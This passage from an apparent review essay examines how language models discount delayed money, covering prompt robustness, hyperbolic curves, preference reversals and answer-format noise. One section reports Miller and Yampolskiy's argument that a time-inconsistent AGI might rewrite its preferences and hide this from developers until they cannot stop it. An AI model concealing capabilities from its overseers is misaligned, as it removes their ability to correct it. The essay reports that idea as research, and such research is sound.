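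Newer models may instead be comparing each offer with what the money could earn in savings accounts or investments, which would produce rates of about 4 to 7 percent. But GPT-4's explanations in 2023 already discussed alternative investments, and it still turned down returns of 100 percent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once took 100 dollars now over 105 in a month, even though it described 5 percent a month as a very high annualized rate. Its explanation was that five dollars didn't justify waiting and keeping track of the payment. The models can evidently make the comparison, but they don't always choose according to it. A direct test would state the interest rate on savings in the prompt, vary it, and check whether the indifference point moves. None of these studies did that. The competency test comes closest, but its prompt specifies the rate the user wants applied, so it measures whether the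 model can follow the instruction and calculate correctly.

The studies also differed in who received the money. Goli and Singh told the model to assume it was a paid survey participant, whereas Fish and colleagues asked it to choose for a user. A model might be more careful with a user's money, or more inclined to give textbook financial advice. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4 handled risk and loss differently when it gave advice than when it played a role, but they did not test delays. The best evidence against this explanation comes from Erdem and Ashok, who told the models they were interested in "your own preference" and still found low discount rates. Models can therefore be patient without choosing for someone else, though doing so may make them more patient.

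The remaining factor is the amounts on offer. The narrow range used by Fish and colleagues could have kept the study from detecting extreme impatience like that of the 2023 version of GPT-4. It could not have produced the rates in the table, because the models accepted many offers well below the maximum. Each question was also a separate prompt, so a model could not have judged an offer by comparing it with the others.

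The evidence points to a change in the models more than in the questions, but it doesn't show what caused the change. The cleanest check would be to give old and new models the same questions, but this is getting harder because companies withdraw old models. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro has no competency score because Google retired it before Fish and colleagues ran that part of the experiment. Giving the 2023 questions to current models would still be easy, and it would show how much of the fall from 119 percent to about 5 percent remains when the wording and amounts stay the same.

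The estimates also don't cover any model released since mid-2026. Among models whose version is known, the newest with a discount rate are from November 2025, and Fish and colleagues finished collecting their data in January 2026. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested the more recent GPT-5.4 on choices under a deadline, but that test doesn't produce a discount rate. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was so different from Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would be unwise to assume the newest models also have discount rates of about 5 percent.

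## Does the preference survive changes of wording, role and answer format?

Most of the discount rates in the previous section come from a single way of asking, so they might reflect the prompt as much as the model. Recent large models give nearly the same rate after a trivial change to the wording. Bigger changes, such as adding a deadline, assigning a role or changing the answer format, often alter the choices, and in some models the choices no longer look like discounting at all.

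### Adding a name

The best evidence of stability comes from an experiment in which Fish and colleagues added a sentence giving the user's name to their usual question. They used 36 names, nine each that Americans tend to associate with white women, white men, Black women and Black men, and tested six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Differences between models accounted for 97.9 percent of the variation in the fitted rates, and differences between names accounted for 0.31 percent. Names with no effect would account for about 0.35 percent by chance, so there is no sign that any name made the models in general more or less patient.

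The 97.9 percent partly reflects the choice of models, because Gemini 3 Pro Preview is so much less patient than the other five that it accounts for most of the variation between models. The delay also matters, but the paper gives it as one month in the description of the design and one year in the results. It's unclear from the text which is right, though the released code should settle it. The table uses each model's rate from the main experiment to estimate what the result would mean under each delay.

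| | If the delay was 1 month | If the delay was 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Range of rates across the six models | 4.4 to 24.8% | 3.4 to 12.0% |
| Typical variation within a model (standard deviation) | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Share explained by the model, without Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44% | 79% |

*Calculated from the published rates, assuming that every model's rate varied equally across names.*

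With a delay of one month, the other five models would be hard to tell apart. The one-month offers rise in steps of 10 cents, each worth about 1.2 points of annual interest, so a variation of one point is smaller than the gap between neighboring offers. The names made little difference in either case.

This analysis tests for names that shift all six models in the same direction, so it could miss an effect that appears in only one model. In a separate comparison, Fish and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave different rates for men's and women's names. The difference was in the same direction as in the Global Preference Survey, an international survey of people.

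A name is also about the smallest change one could make to the prompt. It is irrelevant to the decision, and the offers, the instruction to choose for a user and the request for reasons all stayed the same. We can't infer from the experiment what would happen if the prompt stated the premium as a percentage, or if the money went to someone else. Fish and colleagues leave open how far their rates apply in other contexts.

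### Adding a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues made a more demanding change by adding a deadline to some of their prompts. They gave each of 30 models 960 prompts asking it to choose between the payments described earlier, 20,000 dollars in six months or at least 100,000 in ten years. If the deadline is one to five years away, only the six-month payment arrives in time, so they count choosing it as coherent and expect a coherent model to do so at least 90 percent of the time.

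The small Qwen3 model at the center of their paper falls far short. It chose the late payment about half the time, which Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced to a tendency to follow the position of the options rather than to uncertainty. Choices made this way look random when researchers pool the two orders.

*Sparks of Rationality* describes a similar case in a test about gambles. One version of the model Olmo3-7B seemed to have no preference between known and unknown odds, but a closer look showed that its choices depended mostly on the order of the options.

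When no deadline was given, the Qwen3 model kept its preference after the options swapped places. This is weak evidence that small models in general have stable preferences, because Rios-Sialer and colleagues chose this model partly for its stability under small changes to the prompt, while the preferences of other models its size drifted.

The amounts also made the test easy. Waiting another nine and a half years for 100,000 dollars instead of 20,000 earns about 18 percent a year, and waiting for 500,000 earns about 40 percent. A model that discounts at 5 percent a year would wait in both cases, while one that discounts at 60 percent would take the 20,000. Neither model is close to indifferent, so a slight tendency to favor the first option wouldn't change its answer. Reordering the options is a harder test when the amounts are close to the point where the model switches from one option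 to the other.

Only commercial models reached 95 to 100 percent coherence with a deadline: the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple two-way rule that failed at longer deadlines. For example, a model that takes the sooner payment whenever the prompt mentions a deadline would score 100 percent with deadlines of one to five years. But it would also take the sooner 20,000 dollars with a deadline of twenty years, even though the larger sum would arrive well before then.

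This test measures whether a model takes the deadline into account, since a payment that misses the deadline is useless at any discount rate. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the model has a stable discount rate. The Qwen3 result does show that a preference can hold when the options are reordered in one prompt but give way to position bias in a closely related one.

### Changing how the model answers

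A model can answer with a single letter or number, or it can reason first. As we saw, reasoning made some models more patient and one more present-biased, so researchers can't apply a standard correction when comparing studies that used different answer formats.

The format can change a model's discount curve even when its choices are orderly. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-8B's choices implied a larger premium for a longer delay, as a discounter's should, whether or not it reasoned first. But the size of the premium differed between the two modes.

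Results for GPT-4o and Grok 3 differed considerably between two studies. Fish and colleagues gave the models one pair of options per prompt and asked for an explanation. GPT-4o had a reliability score of 0.87 and an early version of Grok 3 had 0.88, so a single interest rate described each model's choices fairly well. Mazyaki and colleagues showed the models a whole price list at once and told them to return only the number of the switching question. GPT-4o's answers were so scattered that the researchers compare models of this kind to random number generators. Grok 3 gave the same answer every time, even when instructed to focus on the present.

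The two studies also offered different amounts, 100 dollars or more in one and 20 cents or less in the other, and may have used different versions of the models. Still, the format alone could cause problems, because a model has to compare eight pairs of payments to find the switching point and can't write out any of the steps.

Grok 3's constant answer could reflect a firm preference or just a tendency to return a particular number. Printing the list in reverse order would help tell these apart, because a firm preference would then produce a different question number.

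### Giving the model an instruction or a role

Mazyaki and colleagues mainly studied whether a prompt can change a model's patience. They tested 12 models with added instructions, such as to be future-oriented, to be present-oriented or to act as a finance minister. They converted each switching point into a discount factor for the three extra weeks of waiting. Their measure of "manipulability" is the average discount factor under the future-oriented instruction minus the average under the present-oriented one. It can be at most 0.33, because the factors they assign range from 0.62 to 0.95.

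Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to this maximum. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when prompted to be future-oriented.

The measure can miss changes in models that are already patient. A factor of 0.95 means the model will wait three weeks to get 20 cents instead of 19, a return of about 143 percent a year. A model that discounts at 5 percent a year would accept that trade without any instruction, so telling it to be future-oriented couldn't raise its score. Such a model can only score well if the present-oriented instruction makes it less patient.

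It isn't obvious that a model should resist these instructions, since someone who tells it to be present-oriented is asking for different choices. But for DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, a single sentence moved the discount factor across most of the range that the list can measure, so any rate for these models should be reported with the prompt that produced it.

The same two models became more patient when given the role of finance minister and less patient when the prompt described a national disaster. The second change could be reasonable, because the disaster prompt mentions scarce resources and an uncertain future, which are good reasons to take money early. The heroin-user role in the questionnaire also made models less patient, though they were still far more patient than the human control group.

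None of the 12 models changed its answers when told that it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues see this as a failure to personalize, but whether the models should have changed their answers depends on the task. If the task were to predict the average answer in each place, the location would be useful information. But a model that became less patient with no other reason than that a user lived in Iran would be stereotyping that user.

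### Inducing an emotion

Sadness tends to make people less willing to wait for money. *Sparks of Rationality* looks for the same effect in language models, using two methods. One puts the emotion in the prompt, and the other adds a pattern associated with the emotion to the model's internal activity as it runs. The models chose between smaller and larger sums, with delays of up to 180 days. The analysis fits this formula to the answers:

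P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

Here σ is the logistic function, d is the delay between the payments, and r is the premium for waiting, as a fraction of the sooner amount. If the model discounts, b₁ should be negative and b₂ positive. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which gives

r = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂

This is a straight line with slope −b₁/b₂. It should slope upward, since a longer wait should require a larger premium. For Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on and no emotion induced, it slopes downward, so the model appears to accept a smaller premium for a longer wait. Most of the other models also fail this test, with Qwen3-8B the clearest exception.

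The formula can't show where a model's choices go wrong, because the fitted probability can only rise or only fall as the delay grows. If a model became more willing to wait as the delay grew to 60 days and less willing after that, the formula would average the two trends into one. The percentage of times the model chose the later reward for each offer would be more informative.

Sadness did not consistently make these choices look more like discounting. A shift toward the sooner payment would also be hard to interpret in a model like Qwen3-4B. We could call it greater impatience in someone with an ordinary discount curve, but Qwen3-4B has no such curve, because the amount needed for it to choose the later payment falls as the wait gets longer. The shift might therefore have nothing to do with time.

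Qwen3-4B did much better with gambles than with delays. With reasoning on, it switched sharply from a sure sum to a lottery once the lottery's average payoff was higher. Prompts that induced emotions also had clear effects in this setting, and the model almost never gambled when the prompt induced fear. Its trouble with delays is therefore not a general inability to answer forced-choice questions.

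### Whose preference does the prompt ask for?

A question about money now or later can be read in at least three ways: as about what the model itself would choose, what it should choose for a user, or what people usually choose. Suppose the offer is 100 dollars now or 110 in a year. A user who owes money on a credit card at 20 percent interest should probably take the 100 dollars, while a user with no debts and savings that earn 4 percent should wait. A model predicting the average person should answer "now", since the typical respondent in the international survey described earlier wanted about 200 dollars to wait a year. None of these answers shows what the model would choose for itself, if it has any preference at all.

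| What the prompt could be asking | What the answer should depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What would you choose? | The model's own preference, if it has one | Mazyaki and colleagues, without a role |
| What would you choose for this user? | The user's debts, savings, needs and wishes | Fish and colleagues |
| What do people choose? | Evidence about human behavior | Goli and Singh, who cast the model as a survey participant |

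When asked for its own preference, a model may instead simulate a person's. Mazyaki and colleagues asked which option "you" would prefer, then asked the models to explain their answers. The explanations from DeepSeek and Qwen3 described their answers as simulations of a plausible human response. Qwen3 switched at question 5 the first time and question 4 the second. Gemini chose question 6, and its later explanation described this as an illustration of how a person might typically respond.

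Like DeepSeek's, these explanations are weak evidence, but the numbers are consistent with them. A model that switches at question 5 has turned down a return of more than 1,500 percent a year at question 4, whereas most recent models require only 4 to 7 percent when they choose for a user. Grok switched at question 2, the first one where waiting pays anything extra, and its explanation discussed discounting the later payment. With so few conversations and such small sums, these results only weakly suggest that some models predict human answers while others calculate.

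The gender difference in Gemini 3 Pro Preview could have a similar cause. The model has to choose on behalf of one user, and it might be drawing on what men and women tend to choose. If so, a group tendency is affecting a decision about an individual who may not share it.

A researcher could separate the three questions by giving the same model the same offers under each wording and fitting a discount rate to each set of answers. If the model's "own" rate matched its predictions about people and differed from the rate it used for users, its supposed preference would probably be a prediction. None of the studies covered here does this. Mazyaki and colleagues come closest by comparing a model told to act as an AI with the same model told to be human. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini made patient choices as AIs, but the comparison doesn't include choosing for a user or predicting what people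 do.

A model's default time preference may not matter much when the user states an interest rate, since recent models are good at applying one. The default matters more when the user gives no rate. Fish and colleagues warn that the model may then follow its own tendencies while the user assumes it is following the user's preferences.

### Do choosing and pricing agree?

A researcher can ask a model what each of two delayed payments is worth today instead of asking it to choose between them. The two methods should rank the payments the same way. If the model values a payment at its amount multiplied by D(t), the discount factor for a delay t, it should choose the payment with the higher present value and also price it higher. This holds for any discount curve, so the test doesn't assume that the model discounts exponentially or hyperbolically.

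People's preferences between gambles often change with the answer format. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, then set a higher selling price on the bet they had turned down.

A 2026 experiment looked for this reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets and asked for the choice and the two prices in separate prompts, ten times each. Let p be the share of answers that choose the safer bet, and q the probability that the safer bet gets the higher price, with ties split evenly. The rate of disagreement is

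p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

If a model chooses the safer bet 90 percent of the time but prices it higher only 40 percent of the time, the disagreement rate is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58 percent. Some of this disagreement might come from pairing noisy answers at random, but at least 50 percent of the pairs must disagree however we match them, because 90 and 40 percent differ by 50 points. The table shows the averages for the main version of the prompt.

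| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| All disagreements | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum disagreement under any pairing | 34.2% | 27.1% |

A model that answered at random would give inconsistent answers half the time, close to the 48.4 percent in the table. But its inconsistencies would split evenly between the two directions, and the minimum would be near zero. These models mostly erred in the same direction as people. More reasoning reduced the problem in all four models but did not eliminate it.

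None of the time-preference studies runs the full test with delayed payments. The closest evidence is the conflict described earlier in Erdem and Ashok's survey, where at least two models chose $3,400 this month over $3,800 next month. This resembles the pattern with gambles, since the amounts those models named elsewhere imply that they value the larger payment more. However, this evidence comes from only one question and relies on median answers from separate sessions.

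A proper test could offer a choice between 100 dollars in one month and 150 dollars in two years. Suppose a model chooses the 100 dollars but, when asked for prices, prices that payment at 97 dollars today and the later one at 110. The choice implies that it discounts at more than 23 percent a year over the 23 months between the payments, while the prices imply about 16 percent. One explanation for the reversals with gambles is that asking for a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. If the same thing happens with delayed payments, models will look more patient when they set prices than when they choose.

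Whether a question asks for a buying price or a selling price could matter as well. *Sparks of Rationality* asked models for the most they would pay for items such as mugs and notebooks, and the least they would accept to sell them. People usually want more to sell something than they would pay for it, but all the models tested gave higher buying prices than selling prices. Qwen3-4B's average was $7.89 to buy and $5.17 to sell.

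If the same ratio applied to money, a model willing to pay 95 dollars for 100 dollars due in a year would sell that future payment for about 62. The buying price implies a discount rate of 5 percent a year, and the selling price implies 61 percent. The gap might be much smaller for money, whose value is easier to judge than a mug's, but researchers who measure time preference through prices would need to ask for both buying and selling prices.

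## What does a hyperbolic curve show?

Mazeika and colleagues found that a hyperbola fits GPT-4o's discount curve much better than an exponential does. In models with higher MMLU scores, the hyperbola fits better and the exponential fits worse. The paper shows the average errors only in graphs, so readers have to estimate the gap by eye.

The researchers call this trend "highly significant" because they think it implies that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". Whether that follows depends on what we compare the hyperbola with.

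### Shape and patience

The table gives the present value of one dollar for four choosers.

| Chooser | Due in 1 month | Due in 12 months | Due in 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 a month | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Exponential, 5% a month | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 a month | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Exponential, 1% a month | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.55 |

The first two choosers discount at the same rate over the first month. After five years, the hyperbolic one values the dollar five times as much, so the researchers are right in this comparison. But the steep hyperbolic chooser in the third row values the distant dollar at only 3 cents, while the patient exponential chooser in the last row values it at 55 cents. The curve's shape shows how the discount rate changes with delay, but we also need k to know how much weight a model gives the future. A trend toward hyperbolic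 curves among more capable models is therefore compatible with rising, falling or constant patience.

It is also unclear how general the hyperbolic shape is. The rates that Fish and colleagues measured for GPT-4o imply that it treated $100 now as equivalent to about $105.70 in one year or $133.80 in five. A hyperbola through the one-year figure predicts $128.50 at five years, and an exponential predicts $131.90. The exponential is closer, but the two predictions differ so little that this is weak evidence.

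In the same data, the annual rate rises between one year and five years for 12 of the 16 models, whereas a hyperbola requires it to fall. It falls between one month and one year for 14 of the 16, but a small fixed charge for the trouble of waiting could explain that. A charge of 50 cents on $100 adds about 6 percentage points to the annual rate over one month, but only half a point over a year. Curvature in the value of money might hide a decline at longer delays. Even so, these models don't show the steady fall in the rate that defines a hyperbola.

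### Where the shape could come from

The simplest explanation is that models learn hyperbolic discounting from human text. People tend to discount this way, and a model that predicts human writing well might reproduce the pattern. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models also have utilities more similar to each other's across a wide range of outcomes, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. They don't apply this idea to discounting, but it would explain why the hyperbola fits better as capability rises.

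Most recent models are far more patient than people, though, and models that copied human discounting in every respect should be about as impatient. Later training might have lowered their discount rate without changing the shape of the curve. A better test would be whether models copy other human habits, such as discounting small sums more steeply than large ones.

Hyperbolic discounting can also be a rational response to risk. Suppose a model discounts delayed payments only for the risk of default. It assigns equal probability to the payer being safe, with no chance of default, or risky, with a 10 percent chance of default each month. A dollar due in one month is then worth 95 cents, a discount of 5 percent. A dollar due in 60 months is worth about 50 cents, an average discount of about 1.1 percent a month. The monthly rate falls because a payer that hasn't defaulted after five years is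 almost certainly safe.

Peter Sozou made this argument in 1998. If the default rate λ is constant but unknown, and the chooser's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance of being paid is exactly hyperbolic:

∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = 1/(1 + kt)

The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, whom Mazeika and colleagues cite on human discounting, also derived the pattern from uncertainty, in their case about when a reward will arrive. If risk explains a model's curve, telling the model that the payment is guaranteed should lower its discount rate and stop the rate from falling with delay.

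The last explanation is that delayed payments are hard to evaluate. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023), in *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, tested this in people by removing the delay. They asked 500 participants to value ordinary delayed payments, such as 50 dollars in 12 months, and payments such as 50 dollars "shrunk" 12 times by 4 percent. Participants would receive the shrunken sum immediately, so the correct value in this example is about 30.60 dollars.

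People undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, just as a hyperbolic discounter would seem to do. With real delays, the implied annual discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. When the sums shrank instead, with no delay, the rate fell by 4.8 points for every 12 steps, or 86 percent as much.

In a second experiment, 645 people answered questions about delays, repeated two sets of them and rated how sure they were of each answer. The answer changed in 60 percent of the repeats. Among decisions that were both certain and consistent, the decline in the discount rate was only a tenth as strong as among the rest, so Enke and colleagues attribute at least 90 percent of the decline to errors. That figure rests on the assumption that uncertainty and inconsistency don't accompany hyperbolic preferences for some other reason.

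Their evidence that difficulty causes the pattern comes from a third experiment, in which they wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic problems and gave people 25 seconds to answer. Inconsistency rose from 60 to 67 percent, and the answers became more hyperbolic.

If the same thing happened in language models, the hyperbola should fade as models get better at arithmetic and more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found the opposite trend, and it still appears when the most erratic models are left out. But a capable model could make the same evaluation error every time.

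### A hyperbola from a constant rate

Imagine a responder whose target is a constant 2 percent a month. It is unsure of its calculation, so it compromises with a default answer, that a later payment should be about 1.5 times the immediate one. If it averages the logarithms of the two with equal weight, its indifference point after n months is

M(n) = √(1.5 × 1.02ⁿ)

| Delay in months | 1 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
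|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target multiple | 1.02 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.61 | 3.28 |
| Multiple it requires | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 2.22 |
| Implied monthly rate | 23.7% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The implied rate falls from 2.7 percent at one year to 1.3 percent at five years, even though the target is constant. The responder's answers are too high at short delays and too low at long ones because the default biases every answer toward 1.5.

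Measured at 1, 6, 12, 24, 36 and 60 months, this responder's discount curve differs from the best-fitting hyperbola by 0.065 on average and from the best-fitting exponential by 0.087, so the hyperbola fits slightly better. The curve is actually quasi-hyperbolic, with β of 0.82 and δ of 0.99. Enke and colleagues got a similar β of 0.85 from the shrinking payments, where no present bias was possible.

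Splitting the delay would expose the problem, but repeating the same question would not, since this responder always gives the same answer. It requires 1.30 times as much to wait six months, so if it requires the same multiple for every six-month wait, two in a row require a multiple of 1.69. Yet it accepts 1.38 when asked about the whole year. No discount curve of any shape gives both multiples for the same year. By contrast, a true hyperbolic chooser with k = 0.05 requires 1.30 for the first six months and 1.23 for the next six, which multiply to the 1.60 it requires for the full year.

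People fail this test. In Enke and colleagues' first experiment, splitting an interval in two raised the implied annual discount rate by about 8 points for delayed payments and 10 points for shrinking ones.

Both the split delay and the shrinking payment would be easy to try on a language model. Recent models scored highly when Fish and colleagues told them which interest rate to apply, so they would probably value a shrunken sum correctly if they could write out the steps. A model seems more likely to fall back on a default when it must reply with a single letter, as in the general template of Mazeika and colleagues, because it cannot write out the calculation.

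### Does the preference reverse?

Mazeika and colleagues always offered the sooner payment immediately, so their results don't show what a model would choose once the later dates were closer.

A hyperbolic curve implies a reversal only if the chooser applies the same discount curve later. *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (Harrison, Lau and Yoo, 2024) distinguishes this condition, temporal stability, from constant (exponential) discounting and from time consistency, which it calls dynamic consistency.

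Harrison and colleagues gave 413 Danish adults choices between real payments in 2009 and questioned 182 of them again in 2010. In the first round, the average discount rate was 10.9 percent a year and β was 1.002, so the curve was almost perfectly exponential. In the second round, the rate was 7.5 percent and β was 0.989. They could not reject constant discounting in the first round, but they did reject temporal stability and dynamic consistency.

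An exponential chooser with these average values can reverse when choosing between 1,000 kroner on some future date and 1,095 a year later. In 2009, this person prefers the 1,000, because 1,095 discounted by one year at 10.9 percent is 987. If the first date arrives in 2010, the 1,095 is worth 1,007 at that year's lower rate, so the person waits. (This ignores curvature in the value of money, which the researchers estimated separately.) This reversal is toward patience, whereas a hyperbola predicts a reversal toward impatience.

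A chooser can also have a hyperbolic curve without reversing its preference. Suppose a chooser's k of 0.1 a month comes entirely from doubts about whether the payer will stay solvent. Like the hyperbolic chooser at the start, it prefers 115 dollars in 14 months to 100 in 12. If the payer is still solvent a year later, the chooser lowers its estimate of the monthly risk from 10 percent to about 4.5. It now values the 115 dollars, due in two months, at 105 dollars, so it still waits instead of taking 100 immediately. The hyperbolic chooser from the start, whose k is still 0.1, values the 115 dollars at 96 and takes the 100.

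The explanations therefore predict different results when the dates move.

| Source of the hyperbola | Both dates moved back equally | Asked again as the dates approach |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like preference learned from text | Shifts toward the later reward | Switches to the sooner reward |
| Unknown risk of not being paid | Shifts toward the later reward | Keeps to its plan if the payer is still sound |
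| Difficulty of evaluating delays | No shift, since the gap between the dates is the same | No switch |

Human data support the first entry in the bottom row. Enke and colleagues found that moving both dates back made people somewhat more patient about real delays, but the effect was no stronger among people who were unsure of their answers. With shrinking payments, the effect reversed. They recommend moving both dates back to measure present bias because evaluation errors don't seem to produce the effect.

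Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran a version of this test on 20 language models, with 1,000 test cases built from 200 business scenarios. Each case cast the model as a manager and used two prompts. One offered a smaller reward immediately or a larger one after a delay, and the other moved both rewards far into the future. The model rated its preference on a seven-point scale. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model leaned more toward the later reward when both were distant.

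The average score was 0.24, while a baseline that answered at random scored about zero. GPT-4o scored 0.22, GPT-4o mini 0.03, and Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, 0.80. Random answers cancel out over so many tests, so the positive average suggests a systematic shift. It is also evidence that difficulty is not the only source of hyperbolic choices in these models.

The scores don't consistently rise with model size. Among Meta's Llama models, the smallest scored 0.00 and the two largest scored 0.38 and 0.41, which fits the trend that Mazeika and colleagues report. But Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.35 with 9 billion parameters and 0.18 with 27 billion. All of these models date from 2024, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

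A positive score also doesn't have to mean that a preference reversed. Malberg and colleagues define the bias as a switch from the sooner reward to the later one, but the formula behind most of their tests compares the two ratings:

score = ±(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the ratings for the two prompts, and the sign depends on the order of the options. Moving from 4 to 3 gives a score with a magnitude of 0.25, which is about the average. So a model could move from strongly to mildly preferring the sooner reward and still get a positive score.

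Even an exponential chooser's ratings might move toward the middle of the scale when both payments are delayed. At a δ of 0.95 a month, the present value of 100 dollars now is 5.20 dollars more than that of 105 dollars in two months. If both payments are a year later, the gap shrinks to 2.80 dollars. If a model rates its preference by the size of the gap, its rating will move toward the midpoint without crossing it. The share of tests in which the rating crossed the midpoint would be a more direct measure of reversal.

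### Asking a model again later

For a person, the more demanding test is to wait and ask again. Waiting doesn't change a language model. Its parameters stay fixed until someone changes them, and it has no record of earlier conversations unless the software supplies one. If a researcher sends the same prompt to the same version a year later with the same settings, the answer probabilities will be the same.

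Predicting a reversal from present choices is easier with a model than with people, because temporal stability, which failed in Denmark, holds automatically for an unchanged model that gets an unchanged prompt. If the model prefers 115 dollars in 14 months to 100 in 12, but 100 dollars now to 115 in two months, it will reverse its choice when a later prompt presents the second question. A researcher can establish this by asking about both pairs today, repeating each question often enough to rule out chance.

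The inference fails if the later prompt contains anything new, as it normally would for an AI agent that keeps notes while working on a long task. A researcher could ask such an agent to plan a choice, advance the date in its notes by a year and ask again. The notes might show that the payer is still solvent, in which case an agent concerned about risk should stick to its plan. They might also include the original choice, which the agent could repeat. Running the test with and without that record would show whether the agent still favors its earlier choice or is only copying it.

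### Why a reversal would matter

An agent that reverses its preferences can't rely on itself to carry out its plans. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) consider what this would mean for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's, in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*. Their example is an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days. On Monday, it prefers 30 dollars on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, but when Tuesday comes it takes the 16.

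They point out that this agent is rational in the economist's sense, since at every moment it has complete and transitive preferences and acts on them. A naive agent would keep making plans and abandoning them. An agent that foresaw this would treat its later self as a different agent with partly opposed interests, and might try to control it. It could commit itself in advance, or leave its later self with fewer resources, less information or less intelligence.

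The agent could also rewrite its own preferences. If it changes its discount function on Monday to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change, the 16 is still worth 8 on Tuesday and the 30 is still worth 10. An agent that wanted to do this might hide the ability from its developers until they could no longer stop it. Miller and Yampolskiy therefore urge developers who can choose an AGI's preferences to choose time-consistent ones.

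They also expect that preferences nobody chose would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because almost every discount function other than the exponential is. That argument is weaker, because we can't infer which discount functions training tends to produce from how many are inconsistent, and training might favor agents that finish what they start.

They also point out in their paper that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate should discount money exponentially at that rate, however it feels about waiting. This matters for the money questions put to language models. Suppose a model manages an account that can borrow at 5 percent a year, and it chooses 1,000 dollars now over 1,500 in a year. It could have chosen the 1,500, borrowed 1,000 now, and had 450 left after repaying 1,050. In that setting, discounting money along a steep hyperbola would be a costly mistake,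 whether or not it reflected a preference.

An agent's later self may be a different model, so its choice can reverse even if neither model has a hyperbolic discount curve. Suppose an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro plans to pass up 100 dollars in one year for 108 in two. The plan makes sense at the 5.3 percent discount rate that Fish and colleagues measured for that model over one-year waits. If the operator has switched to Gemini 3 Pro Preview by the time the 100 dollars is available, the agent takes it, because the new model's one-year rate of 12 percent makes the 108 worth only about 96.

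## What do consistency failures reveal about a model?

Suppose a model chooses repeatedly between 100 dollars now and a larger sum in a year. It picks the later sum 30 percent of the time when that sum is 105 dollars, 55 percent at 120, 45 percent at 140 and 70 percent at 200. No single indifference point fits these choices well, but the model may still have a time preference. These choices have at least five possible explanations, each of which predicts a different result in a further test.

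| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The question format adds noise | Swap the order and labels of the options | Answers become regular once the effect of position is removed |
| The model gets the arithmetic wrong | State the interest rate | Answers become regular when the model no longer has to work it out |
| The model has several preferences | Assign it different roles | Answers are regular within each role but differ between roles |
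| The model is indifferent or undecided | Allow a third answer | The model picks the third answer where its forced choices were split |
| The model has no time preference and completes a familiar text | Use unfamiliar rewards and delays | Answers become less regular as the questions become less familiar |

The explanations can overlap. A model that is bad at compound interest may also favor option A.

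### Noise from the answer format

A model could have an orderly discount curve and still give erratic answers because the letter attached to an option affects the choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offers a useful way to describe this. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it might produce. If it must reply with "A" or "B" alone, and the temperature is 1, the probability of "A" is

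P(A) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

where u(A) and u(B) are the two logits. This is the same formula as the conditional logit, a standard economic model of choice from the work of Daniel McFadden, so the paper treats the logits as utilities.

Suppose the later reward's logit is 0.5 higher than the sooner one's, and whichever option is labeled "A" gets an extra 3. The model then picks the later reward 97 percent of the time when it is option A and 8 percent of the time when it is option B, or 52 percent when the two orders are pooled. The logit differences in the two orders are 3.5 and −2.5, which average to 0.5. Without the letter bias, a difference of 0.5 would mean the model chose the later reward 62 percent of the time. A researcher with access to the logits can therefore recover a preference that barely shows in the pooled answers, as long as the letter bias is equally strong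 in every question.

This is the best-tested of the five explanations, because several of the studies described earlier swapped the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* supports it, although that paper is about investment portfolios rather than delays. The models responded coherently to the economic content of the questions, and their main failures came from features of the prompt that should have made no difference. However, the formula is not evidence of a preference, because it also holds for a model that always picks "A".

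### Errors in arithmetic

A model might require a fixed return, such as 10 percent a year, but misjudge what each offer pays. For example, taking 109 dollars in seven months instead of 100 dollars now earns about 16 percent a year. A model that must answer with one letter can't write out the calculation, so it might turn down this offer and accept a worse one. If so, its errors should be most common when the amounts and delays make the return hard to calculate.

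The competency test of Fish and colleagues doesn't establish whether arithmetic is the main cause of conflicting answers, because it gives the model the required return. A better test would show the annual return next to each offer and let the model decide whether it is high enough. If the answers still conflicted, arithmetic would not be the main cause.

### Several preferences in one model

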